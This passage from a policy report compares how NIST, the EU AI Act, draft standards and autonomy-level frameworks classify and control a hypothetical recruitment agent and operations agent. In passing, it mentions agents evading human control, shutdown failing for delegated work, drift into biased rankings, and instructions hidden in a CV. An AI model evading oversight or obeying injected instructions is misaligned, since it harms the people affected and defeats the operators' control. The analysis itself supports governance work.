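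Security is still a sensible place to start, because NIST has decades of experience with it and engineers broadly agree on what a stolen password is, but not on what a fair ranking is. Identifying agents and logging their actions also helps with other harms. If a rejected applicant complains, the employer first has to establish which agent ranked her, which version of the model it used and who authorised it to do so. Without those records, an investigation into discrimination could fail before anyone assessed whether the ranking was fair.

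NIST has also begun to look at harm that involves no attacker. In their replies to the request for information, Anthropic and Microsoft argued that existing definitions of a security incident don't fit an agent that causes harm while using its legitimate access. US law defines an incident mainly as someone acting without lawful authority or breaking a law or security policy. That definition may not cover an outage that the operations agent causes with a change it had permission to make.

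More than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on incidents in May 2026. NIST's report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks, and lists updating NIST's incident response guidelines as future work. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance on agents that act outside their instructions, including in ways that are not cybersecurity incidents.

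These additions help more with sudden failures than with gradual ones. Somebody can detect, stop and report an unauthorised payment. The recruitment agent, however, would be ranking applicants as the employer asked. Bias in its rankings might count as a malfunction, but there would be no single event to trigger an alert.

The emphasis on security could matter more as these documents gain influence. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use NIST's standards as a measure of reasonable care, and they expect government buyers and insurers to include them in their requirements. An employer might then have to prove that its recruitment agent had short-lived credentials, but have no comparable document on how to test the agent's rankings. It would still depend on discrimination law and the AI RMF's general advice about bias for that.

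## The EU AI Act: risk tiers set by purpose, and the standards behind them

Much more specific rules apply to the recruitment agent in the European Union. The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, covers AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU. It sorts systems into tiers mainly by intended purpose, which is the use the supplier describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Act lists hiring as a high-risk purpose, but running a company's servers usually doesn't count as one, however much damage an agent could do there. The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, partly because the supporting standards are late.

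Most duties fall on either the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, or the deployer, which uses it. If the employer buys the recruitment agent from a software company, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The company with the operations agent built the agent itself, so it is both provider and deployer.

The Act has no separate tier for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover agents. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

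### The four tiers

The Act bans a short list of practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, exploiting people's age or disability in ways that cause significant harm, and inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A recruitment agent that read applicants' emotions from video interviews would probably break the last ban. The Commission considers the bans on manipulation and exploitation particularly relevant to agents, whose developers may need to build in safeguards.

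Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break these bans without intending that use if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The bans are unusual for the Act because they depend on what a system can do as well as its purpose.

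The Act allows high-risk systems, but most of its duties apply to them. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

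Some systems have only transparency duties. Under Article 50, providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. The European Commission includes AI agents among the systems that must identify themselves. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026 and can also cover high-risk systems. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the people an agent affects may not be its users. For example, an applicant who gets an email from the recruitment agent did not choose to use it.

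Everything else falls into the lowest tier, where the Act requires very little. Companies must take steps to support their staff's AI literacy, but since this year's amendments they no longer have to guarantee a particular level of it.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A provider can keep an Annex III system out of the high-risk tier if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also do at least one of the following:

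- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past human decisions, without replacing the human assessment
- prepare for an assessment that is relevant to one of the listed uses

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people by automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. The recruitment agent could not qualify because ranking applicants is profiling, although a tool that converts CVs into one format could.

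The provider makes this decision itself, but it must document its reasons before launch and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask to see the assessment.

*EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences employment decisions, even when a human makes the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox similarly notes that the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems, so having it does not change a system's classification.

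A provider can't avoid the high-risk tier by splitting an agent into smaller ones either. According to another law firm, Freshfields, the draft guidelines assess agents that work together as a whole. Only a genuinely separable component with a strictly procedural or preparatory role can stay outside the tier. The calendar agent that books interviews might qualify if it doesn't influence who gets one.

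### What high risk triggers

The table gives the main duties. Most of them fall on the provider, and the examples are invented.

| Article | Duty | Example for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 9 Risk management | Identify, reduce and keep reviewing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Consider whether older applicants rank lower |
| 10 Data | Use suitable and representative data, and examine it for bias | Check which age groups the test data covers |
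| 11 Technical documentation | Show how the system complies, before launch | Describe the model, the prompt and the tools |
| 12 Logging | Build the system to record events automatically | Record each ranking and email |
| 13 Instructions | Tell deployers about its abilities, limits and accuracy | Warn about job types that it ranks poorly |
| 14 Human oversight | Let people monitor, override and stop the system | Let a recruiter reverse a rejection |
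| 15 Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach and keep an appropriate level of each | Resist instructions hidden in a CV |
| 17 Quality management | Run documented processes for compliance | Define who approves a new model |
| 43 and 47–49 Conformity assessment | Assess the system, declare that it complies, add the CE mark and register it | Complete all four steps before the first sale |
| 72 and 73 After launch | Monitor the system and report serious incidents | Report discrimination that breaks EU law |
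| 26 Deployers' duties | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, keep logs for at least six months and inform the people affected | Tell applicants that the employer uses AI |

These duties are far more specific than the outcomes in the AI RMF, but the Act doesn't set a maximum error rate either. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so the employer still wouldn't find a five-point limit on the gap between age groups. The main difference from the AI RMF is that a public authority can reject the company's judgement. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a large company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

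For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Only biometric systems may need a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated. The binding law therefore lets the recruitment agent's supplier check its own product, while a voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate requires an independent audit. An authority can investigate later, but the agent may have ranked thousands of people by then.

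This year's amendments do mention "agentic AI" in one place, a new list of technologies that notified bodies will use to define what they can assess. Since AI used in hiring doesn't need assessment by a notified body, this will matter mainly for biometric agents and agents in products such as medical devices.

The amendments also ease the conflict between privacy and fairness. Under strict conditions, providers and deployers may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health records, to find and correct bias when other data is not sufficient.

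### How the Act classifies the two agents

The recruitment agent is high-risk because point 4 of Annex III covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Its underlying technology does not affect its tier. Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine common types and class recruitment agents as high-risk. They note that an agent that screens CVs and one that summarises meetings may share the same design but be subject to completely different legal requirements.

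The operations agent would normally be in the lowest tier. Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An ordinary online shop is not critical infrastructure. Even in a power company, the agent would be covered only if it were a safety component. Under the amended definition, that means it is meant to prevent danger to people or property, or would endanger them if it failed. An agent that tidies files on the billing servers would not qualify, but one that changes settings on the computers that keep the grid stable probably would.

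The company with the operations agent therefore has almost no duties under the Act, even if the agent could expose every customer's address in one night. Other EU laws address part of this risk. For example, data protection law requires the company to secure personal data, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software products. But Nannini and colleagues argue that no EU law requires a software agent outside the high-risk tier to be safe in normal operation before it goes on the market. The Cyber Resilience Act deals with attacks and security failures, and the general law on consumer product safety probably doesn't cover pure software.

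Treating the two agents differently is partly defensible. A company already has strong reasons to keep its servers running, while rejected applicants have no influence over the software that ranked them. A list of purposes is also easy to apply, since an employer can find out that hiring is high-risk before buying a tool. Under the AI RMF, each company decides how seriously to take the same tool's risks.

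But the list is a poor guide to how much harm a particular system could do. Dhiman reports that scholars criticise the tiers as largely static because they depend on a predetermined list rather than the measured likelihood and severity of harm. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses, but only within the eight existing areas, so adding agents that run ordinary companies' servers would take new legislation. Some other schemes set tiers by an agent's autonomy and would treat the operations agent very differently.

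### Separate duties for the underlying model

Most agents run on a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks. The model's developer often rents it to other companies. The Act regulates these models separately under Chapter V, whose duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. A model's provider must write technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

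Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because these models may pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train poses such risk. The Commission can designate others, and a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. Providers must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft and test them, including with simulated attacks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply, and some of its measures cover the models' use in agents.

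The model inside the operations agent may therefore face stricter rules than the agent itself. These rules would help if the model had a general tendency to evade human control, but not if the company had given a well-behaved model too much access to its servers.

A company that builds an agent on a rented model does not normally become the model's provider. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, the company becomes the provider only if it retrains the model using more than a third of the computing power originally used to train it. Writing a prompt and connecting tools falls far below this threshold. If the agent is high-risk, though, the agent's provider has to obtain the model's documentation and account for the model's known weaknesses.

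### Agents sold for any purpose

Classifying by purpose is hardest when an agent has no specific purpose. Suppose a supplier sells an office agent that can "handle any task in your business". It can read files, compare documents and send emails, so it can also rank job applicants.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude those uses, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. The office agent could therefore be high-risk before any customer uses it for hiring.

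The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption that widely marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that it may set a high bar for providers. According to Nannini and colleagues, the supplier can respond either by excluding uses such as hiring and credit, both in its contracts and by technical means, or by designing the agent for the strictest tier it can foresee.

A supplier can easily exclude hiring from an agent's intended uses on paper, but blocking it technically is harder, because ranking CVs takes the same abilities as comparing price quotes. The Commission's approach at least stops a supplier from advertising an agent for every use without accepting responsibility for any of them. It also means that two identical agents could fall into different tiers because the marketing material for one is worded more carefully.

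The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines anyway. According to *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation closed on 23 July and the final version should appear by the end of the year.

### When a customer becomes the provider

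Under Article 25, a customer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A substantial modification is a change after launch that the provider didn't plan for in its conformity assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose the provider assessed.

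*AAIF's The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, from an industry foundation, gives an example of the third route. A company connects a document summariser to its hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. The software is the same, but the company has given it a high-risk purpose and must now meet the provider's duties, from technical documentation to the CE mark. Many companies could do this by accident, since an employee might be able to connect the records in ten minutes.

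It is less clear whether connecting the recruitment agent to the mail system makes the employer a provider, because the agent is already high-risk. If the supplier planned for the agent to send rejections and assessed it on that basis, the employer remains a deployer. If the supplier assessed an agent that only ranks people, the connection may be a substantial modification that makes the employer the provider.

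Giving an agent new tools does not by itself raise its risk tier. If the company let its operations agent delete whole databases, the agent would stay in the lowest tier because its purpose would still be to run ordinary servers.

When a customer becomes the provider, the original supplier stops being the provider of that system. It must still cooperate, and since the amendments this includes giving the customer technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. These duties don't apply if the supplier clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The customer may then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to meet them.

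Under the draft guidelines on open-ended systems, the supplier's wording matters even more. If the office agent already counts as high-risk, an employer that uses it for hiring hasn't changed the agent's purpose, so the supplier probably remains the provider. If the supplier clearly excluded hiring, responsibility passes to the employer.

The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models, tools and services, setting out the information and help they will give the provider. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. The recruitment agent's provider could therefore need an agreement with the supplier of the calendar agent.

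### Changes that nobody decided to make

An agent can also change without anyone modifying it. Suppose the recruitment agent keeps notes from past hiring rounds, and they show that applicants from one town often withdraw. The agent might then start to rank people from there lower, without any change by the supplier or the employer.

By contrast, Nannini and colleagues say that behaviour the provider foresaw and tested, such as choosing between tools on a documented list, is not a substantial modification. Learning that changes the model itself after launch may be one if the provider didn't assess it. Unplanned drift is the hardest case because it is gradual, while the law treats a modification as an event with a date. They suggest saving regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassessing it once the difference passes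 a set limit.

The April 2026 paper concludes that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. That was premature, since the high-risk rules did not yet apply, and the EU has since postponed them. The argument will be much stronger from December 2027, because a provider that can't tell whether its agent has changed will struggle to show that the agent still complies.

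### Harmonised standards and JTC 21

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and effective oversight, but engineers need to know what to build and test. Harmonised standards are supposed to provide that detail. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, their experts draft it, and national bodies comment and vote. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

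Once the standard is cited, authorities must presume that a system that follows it meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers. This is called presumption of conformity. An authority can still prove that the system breaks the law. A provider can also comply without following the standard, but it must then prove compliance itself.

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, which draws on more than 1,000 experts. These are its main drafts ("prEN" marks a draft European standard).

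| Draft | Subject | Articles | Relevance to agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Coordinates the provider's compliance work |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Takes the level of autonomy into account |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12–14 | Covers oversight of systems that act over many steps |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Covers performance measures and tests |
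| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Covers permissions and access to tools |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Covers tests like the employer's comparison of age groups |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality | 10 | Covers training and test data |

The draft quality management standard, prEN 18286, connects the other standards. For each AI system, the provider identifies which of the Act's requirements apply and chooses how to meet each one. The supplier of the recruitment agent, for instance, might list human oversight and follow prEN 18229-1 to meet that requirement. The draft also covers monitoring after launch, reporting of serious incidents and record-keeping. A company that already has a quality system for a regulated field such as medical devices can extend it.

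prEN 18286 depends on the other drafts for technical detail, so following it alone would not be enough, and delays spread from one draft to another. Nannini and colleagues report that prEN 18286 finished its public enquiry, the main round of comments, in January 2026, when the other six had not started theirs. The risk management draft alone had more than 400 requests for reconsideration. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that six of the most delayed drafts could go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote. They aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026, but no standard for the Act's high-risk duties seems to have reached the Official Journal by early December.

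The standards may also disappoint companies that use agents. Nannini and colleagues cite a report by the Future Society, a think tank, which predicted that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents. The drafts deal with AI systems in general, and most of the research on attacks against agents came too late for the cybersecurity draft. Still, if the Act covered the operations agent, a general standard that required providers to enforce permissions outside the model would prevent many of the agent's possible mistakes.

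### Why ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity

ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard, but not a harmonised one. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* lists JTC 21 as the committee responsible for the European edition. Adopting an international standard in Europe and citing it in the Official Journal are separate steps, and only citation creates the presumption of conformity. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* confirms that the European edition is unchanged, so it adds nothing to align the standard with the Act.

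Citing ISO/IEC 42001 would make little sense anyway, because it doesn't fit Article 17 well enough. According to a December 2025 JTC 21 newsletter quoted by Nannini and colleagues, the standard does not cover all of the Act's quality management requirements. The Act's duties also apply to every high-risk system a company provides, not only those covered by its certificate.

ISO/IEC 42001 also defines risk differently from the Act. It treats risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, whereas the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The Act's high-risk duties aim to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Nannini and colleagues write that ISO/IEC 42001 addresses risk to the organisation, while prEN 18286 addresses risk to people outside it.

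The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 also covers people outside the company. The larger difference between the standard and the Act is who decides which risks are acceptable. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a manager can accept a remaining risk that the system will rank older applicants lower, if the company's own criteria allow it. Under the Act, the provider also makes the first judgement, but an authority can overrule it and order the system off the market.

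A certified company would still have a head start, since it already keeps an inventory, risk assessments and logs. Determining how much of this work it can reuse requires comparing the documents in detail.

### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

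Late standards were a major reason for the delay. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council say that the lack of standards and guidance, together with the slow creation of national authorities, threatened to raise costs so much that keeping the original date was not justified. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission's own guidelines on classification were due on 2 February but came out in May. It also reports that more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, so some of the pressure came from companies that would have welcomed a delay in any case.

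According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Commission first proposed that the Annex III rules apply six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than December 2027. Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around. But if the standards are late again, providers will have to comply without them unless the EU postpones the rules a second time. The European edition of the logging standard, for example, is due only about six months before the deadline.

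No AI system legally counts as high-risk until the new dates, according to a Council of the EU working paper on the proposal. The employer's recruitment agent must already identify itself to applicants, but its supplier does not yet have to meet the Act's requirements on bias, logging or human oversight. Discrimination and data protection law still apply.

Agents launched before the deadline are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. For example, a supplier that launches a recruitment agent in November 2027 can keep selling the same design after the deadline without meeting those duties. Agents change so often that the exemption should rarely last long, but it gives suppliers a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest.

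## Risk tiers based on what an agent can do

The EU AI Act normally puts the operations agent in its lowest tier because running ordinary servers is not a high-risk purpose. Several newer schemes instead grade agents by how much they do without a person, which systems they can change, and whether anyone can undo their actions. The operations agent would rank near the top of most of these schemes. None of them is law, and companies mostly apply them to themselves.

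### Five levels defined by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent's design lets it operate without its user. It sorts agents into five levels by what the user still has to do. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | User's role | What the user still does | The operations agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
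| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Suggests a command when an engineer asks for one |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Clears old files while the engineer repairs the network |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and acts | Asks which services matter most tonight |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and helps when the agent gets stuck | Wakes the engineer before it changes access to customer data |
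| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can only switch the agent off | Changes any setting overnight |

The operations agent moved from level 5 to level 4 when the company required an engineer's approval for changes to data access, although its model and tools stayed the same. Feng and colleagues give a similar example of a research agent that could run at any of the five levels. They regard autonomy as the developer's choice, so a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every step.

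A high autonomy level doesn't necessarily mean high risk. An agent that does sums without supervision is very autonomous, but it can't do much damage if its only tool is a calculator. The level becomes informative when combined with a list of the agent's tools. Feng and colleagues suggest level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but see a possible use for it in closed environments such as simulations.

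The levels impose no duties by themselves. Feng and colleagues propose adding some through "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and evidence that it stays at or below the claimed level, and the outside body would run its own tests. Each certificate would cover a particular model, prompts, tools and working environment, and a change to any of these could invalidate it. Such a certificate would suit agents better than a three-year certificate for a management system, but the company with the operations agent might need to renew it every few weeks.

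### The levels in the Berkeley profile

The Berkeley profile, which extends the AI RMF to agents, has six levels, from L0, where a person directly controls the system, to L5, where the user only observes. According to PPC Land, agents at L4 and L5 need emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and role-based permissions. Because both levels share these requirements, a company could not avoid them by adding a single approval step to an L5 agent. Companies that buy agents should also ask suppliers to disclose each agent's level.

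The profile also recommends that software monitor routine actions, people review unusual or high-stakes ones, and a senior committee handle the most critical decisions.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) criticises the profile for treating an agent's work as a series of separate steps that a person can review. For example, the profile suggests calling in a human after a certain period without supervision or a certain number of requests to other software. By then, the agent may already have made the important decisions. Shutting the agent down also doesn't stop other agents it has passed work to. The article recommends checking each sensitive action before the agent carries it out.

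This is good advice, but the criticism is partly unfair. The profile also suggests a human check when an agent requests something outside its agreed scope, which can happen before any damage. According to PPC Land, the profile also calls for checks on agents' plans before they act and human approval of messages to outsiders. The article promotes its author's own list of 48 controls, so the author has a reason to stress the gaps in a rival document. The article's point about delegated work is harder to answer.

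### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its own framework for agents at Davos on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's launch notice, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. The full text is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA, the government's infocomm and media authority, revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

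IMDA separates an agent's action-space, the range of things it can do, from its autonomy. The action-space depends on the agent's tools and permissions. An agent might work only in a sealed test environment, or it might have access to the company's internal systems or outside services, and that access might be read-only. Its autonomy depends on how detailed its instructions are and how closely people are involved. The operations agent has a large action-space and a lot of autonomy.

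A company judges the risk by how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. The severity depends on what the agent is used for, how sensitive the data is, which systems the agent can reach, and whether people can reverse its actions. The likelihood rises with autonomy, task complexity, exposure to untrusted outside data and the number of interacting agents. Because IMDA includes the agent's use, its approach can catch risks that grading by autonomy alone would miss. For example, a recruitment agent that only advises a recruiter has little autonomy, but its advice can still keep an applicant from getting a job.

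Some of the recruitment agent's own actions are also easier to reverse than others. It can move an interview it booked at the wrong time, but it can't unsend a rejection. IMDA lists external messages among the irreversible actions that might need human approval, along with payments and permanent deletion. It also suggests approval for high-stakes decisions and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database unrelated to its job.

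The other recommendations are mostly about limiting what an agent can reach. Companies should give it only the access its task needs, have it follow a fixed procedure where one exists, and be able to take it offline. They should also give it its own identity, test it before launch, introduce it gradually and keep monitoring it. IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt. It sets no numbered tiers and leaves each company to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

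Some of the companies in IMDA's case studies created their own tiers. Dayos, a business software company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Dayos tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
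| 1 | 60% | Password resets, status inquiries | Resolve the request with the user, subject to an audit of a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Changes to security or permissions | Nothing |

If the company with the operations agent copied these tiers, only engineers could make the change that exposed its customer records.

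Dayos grades each type of work instead of giving the whole agent a single level, which would have to cover both trivial and dangerous jobs. This seems more useful because the agent can clear temporary files alone without also being free to change permissions. The weakness is that the agent itself judges how complex each request is. If it mistook a permission change for a simple access request, it might handle the request alone, and the next audit that could catch the mistake might be two weeks away.

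### An illustrative loss calculation

A rough calculation can show why reach and reversibility matter as much as the number of tasks an agent performs. Every figure here is invented. The formula is:

Expected yearly loss = runs per year × chance of a harmful action per run × share not stopped in time × average loss

Suppose the recruitment agent runs 50,000 times a year and takes a harmful action once in every 10,000 runs, or five times a year. Recruiters catch four of these actions in time and the fifth costs the employer $40,000, so the expected loss is $40,000 a year. The operations agent runs only 5,000 times a year, so at the same rate it takes a harmful action once every two years. Engineers stop half of these actions in time, but the others cost $4 million each on average. The expected loss is $1 million a year, 25 times that of the recruitment agent.

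The order can easily change:

| Agent and change | Calculation | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment agent, no change | 50,000 × 0.0001 × 0.2 × $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Operations agent, no change | 5,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 × $4 million | $1 million |
| Operations agent, with careful approval of risky actions | 5,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 × $4 million | $20,000 |
| Operations agent, unable to change access to customer data | 5,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 × $100,000 | $25,000 |
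| Recruitment agent, able to send rejections itself | 50,000 × 0.0001 × 0.8 × $40,000 | $160,000 |

In the third row, an engineer reviews every risky action and misses only 2% of the harmful ones, half of which the existing safeguards stop. In the fourth row, nobody approves the agent's actions, but it no longer has the permission that made its worst mistakes so damaging. Either change brings its expected loss below that of the original recruitment agent. In the last row, the recruitment agent can send rejections itself, so recruiters catch far fewer of its mistakes and its expected loss quadruples.

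The chance of a harmful action is probably the hardest figure to estimate. To be 95% sure that it is below one in 10,000, a company would need to see about 30,000 runs in a row without harm. The operations agent would take six years to complete that many, and its supplier would replace the model several times during that period. Trial runs on a copy of the system can speed this up if the copy is realistic enough.

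The formula also treats harmful actions as isolated accidents, which doesn't fit the recruitment agent's bias. If the agent ranks older applicants lower, it may do so in every run that includes them. The formula also counts only the employer's money, so it leaves out what a qualified applicant loses when she doesn't get the job.

#### How an average can hide a disaster

Very different sets of accidents could produce the operations agent's average loss of $4 million. For example, the average would be $4 million if 99 of every 100 accidents cost $1 million and the other cost $301 million. On these figures, an accident gets past the safeguards about once every four years, so a $301 million accident would happen about once every 400 years.

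The company could run the agent for a decade, see two or three accidents costing $1 million each, and conclude that $4 million was too pessimistic. But if 400 companies ran similar agents, one of them would face the $301 million loss in a typical year and might not survive. A company should therefore also ask how much its agent's worst plausible action would cost and whether the company could pay.

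*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reach, reversibility and the sensitivity of its data. To keep a low average from hiding a high risk, the framework puts any agent with a single 3 in the high tier, along with any agent at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. In one example, a tool that advises people on decisions averages only 1.42 but is in the high tier because it handles regulated data.

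Each tier has recommended controls. Low-risk agents need documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Medium-risk agents also need measures such as a kill switch and closer monitoring. For high-risk agents, Liu and colleagues recommend outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators, and possibly board approval before launch.

This approach is blunt. Of the seven example types of agent, four score as high risk, three as medium and none as low. Even a tool that completes lines of code is medium risk. The operations agent would probably be high risk because it can do irreversible damage, and the recruitment agent because it handles applicants' personal data.

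Liu and colleagues acknowledge that critics may find this too restrictive. They reply that no number of low scores should cancel out a high one, and that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards. That is reasonable for deciding which agents need a closer look, but a company would still need something like the loss calculation to decide which of two high-risk agents to fix first.

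### Whether anyone can measure autonomy

Assessors can only agree on an agent's level if they use the same scale, and there are many scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, includes one that describes the AI as a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. Feng and colleagues' scale describes the user's role instead, which is collaborator at level 2 and consultant at level 3. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Levels of Autonomy* has six levels modelled on those for self-driving cars. Customers therefore learn little from a supplier's advertisement for a "level 3 agent" unless it names the scale.

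Feng and colleagues suggest measuring autonomy with what they call an assisted evaluation. Testers first have the agent attempt a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it doesn't, they repeat the tasks with a user who can approve or reject its actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. An agent that needs less help gets a higher level.

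An agent's level also depends on the success rate testers require. An agent that completes 85% of its tasks alone would be level 5 if the testers required 80%, but a lower level if they required 95%. The method also reveals more about what an agent can do alone than about what its owner lets it do.

*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil (2026), uses separate scales for a system's capability and the autonomy it is allowed. A reviewer at the company first rates capability from C1 to C5. This rating limits the allowed autonomy, which runs from A1 to A5. The company then chooses a level within that limit at which it considers the risk acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company redesigns the system.

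One of ExxonMobil's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can work towards a goal without supervision (C4), but the company runs it at A3, where a person supervises and approves consequential actions, because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It could carry out tasks itself (C3), but the company allows it only to give advice (A2), partly because a wrong decision about equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

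Separating the scales for capability and allowed autonomy answers much of the measurement objection. Capability remains hard to measure, but an auditor can check allowed autonomy by having the agent attempt a forbidden action and seeing whether the software blocks it. ExxonMobil's evidence is still thin, since it covers only two systems, both described by the company's own staff. They leave for future work how much reviewers' ratings vary.

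### Companies that grade their own agents

A lower tier usually means less work, so a company has a reason to grade its agents low. Under ARC, the company chooses the scores and the autonomy level itself. Liu and colleagues admit that people may interpret the scoring differently. They describe each score in detail to try to limit this, and tell companies to reassess an agent when its abilities, tools or setting change.

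The scale's own examples suggest that detailed descriptions may not be enough. In them, transaction agents can make purchases and payments but get a 1 for "action authority", the score for agents that only read or advise. Full authority to carry out transactions should get a 3, which would move these agents from the medium tier to the high one. If the scale's own examples can contain such a generous score, a busy manager could easily give one too without meaning to cheat.

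Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body test the agent before it gets a certificate. This would help, but they would allow private companies to issue certificates, so a developer might look for a lenient issuer.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) would require companies to justify each increase in an agent's autonomy. An agent starts by giving recommendations, then shares the work with people, then does limited tasks under review. It may work more independently, within set rules, only after it has proved reliable. A company that rated its agent in too low a tier would then have to give it less freedom, so it would gain little by cheating.

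Cheng and colleagues don't give a figure for how much evidence is enough, and they illustrate the approach with an email agent but don't test it. Requiring a good record before each promotion should reveal common mistakes. But probably few companies would wait long enough to find rare and expensive ones, given the six years of runs in the loss calculation.

### Approval that becomes routine

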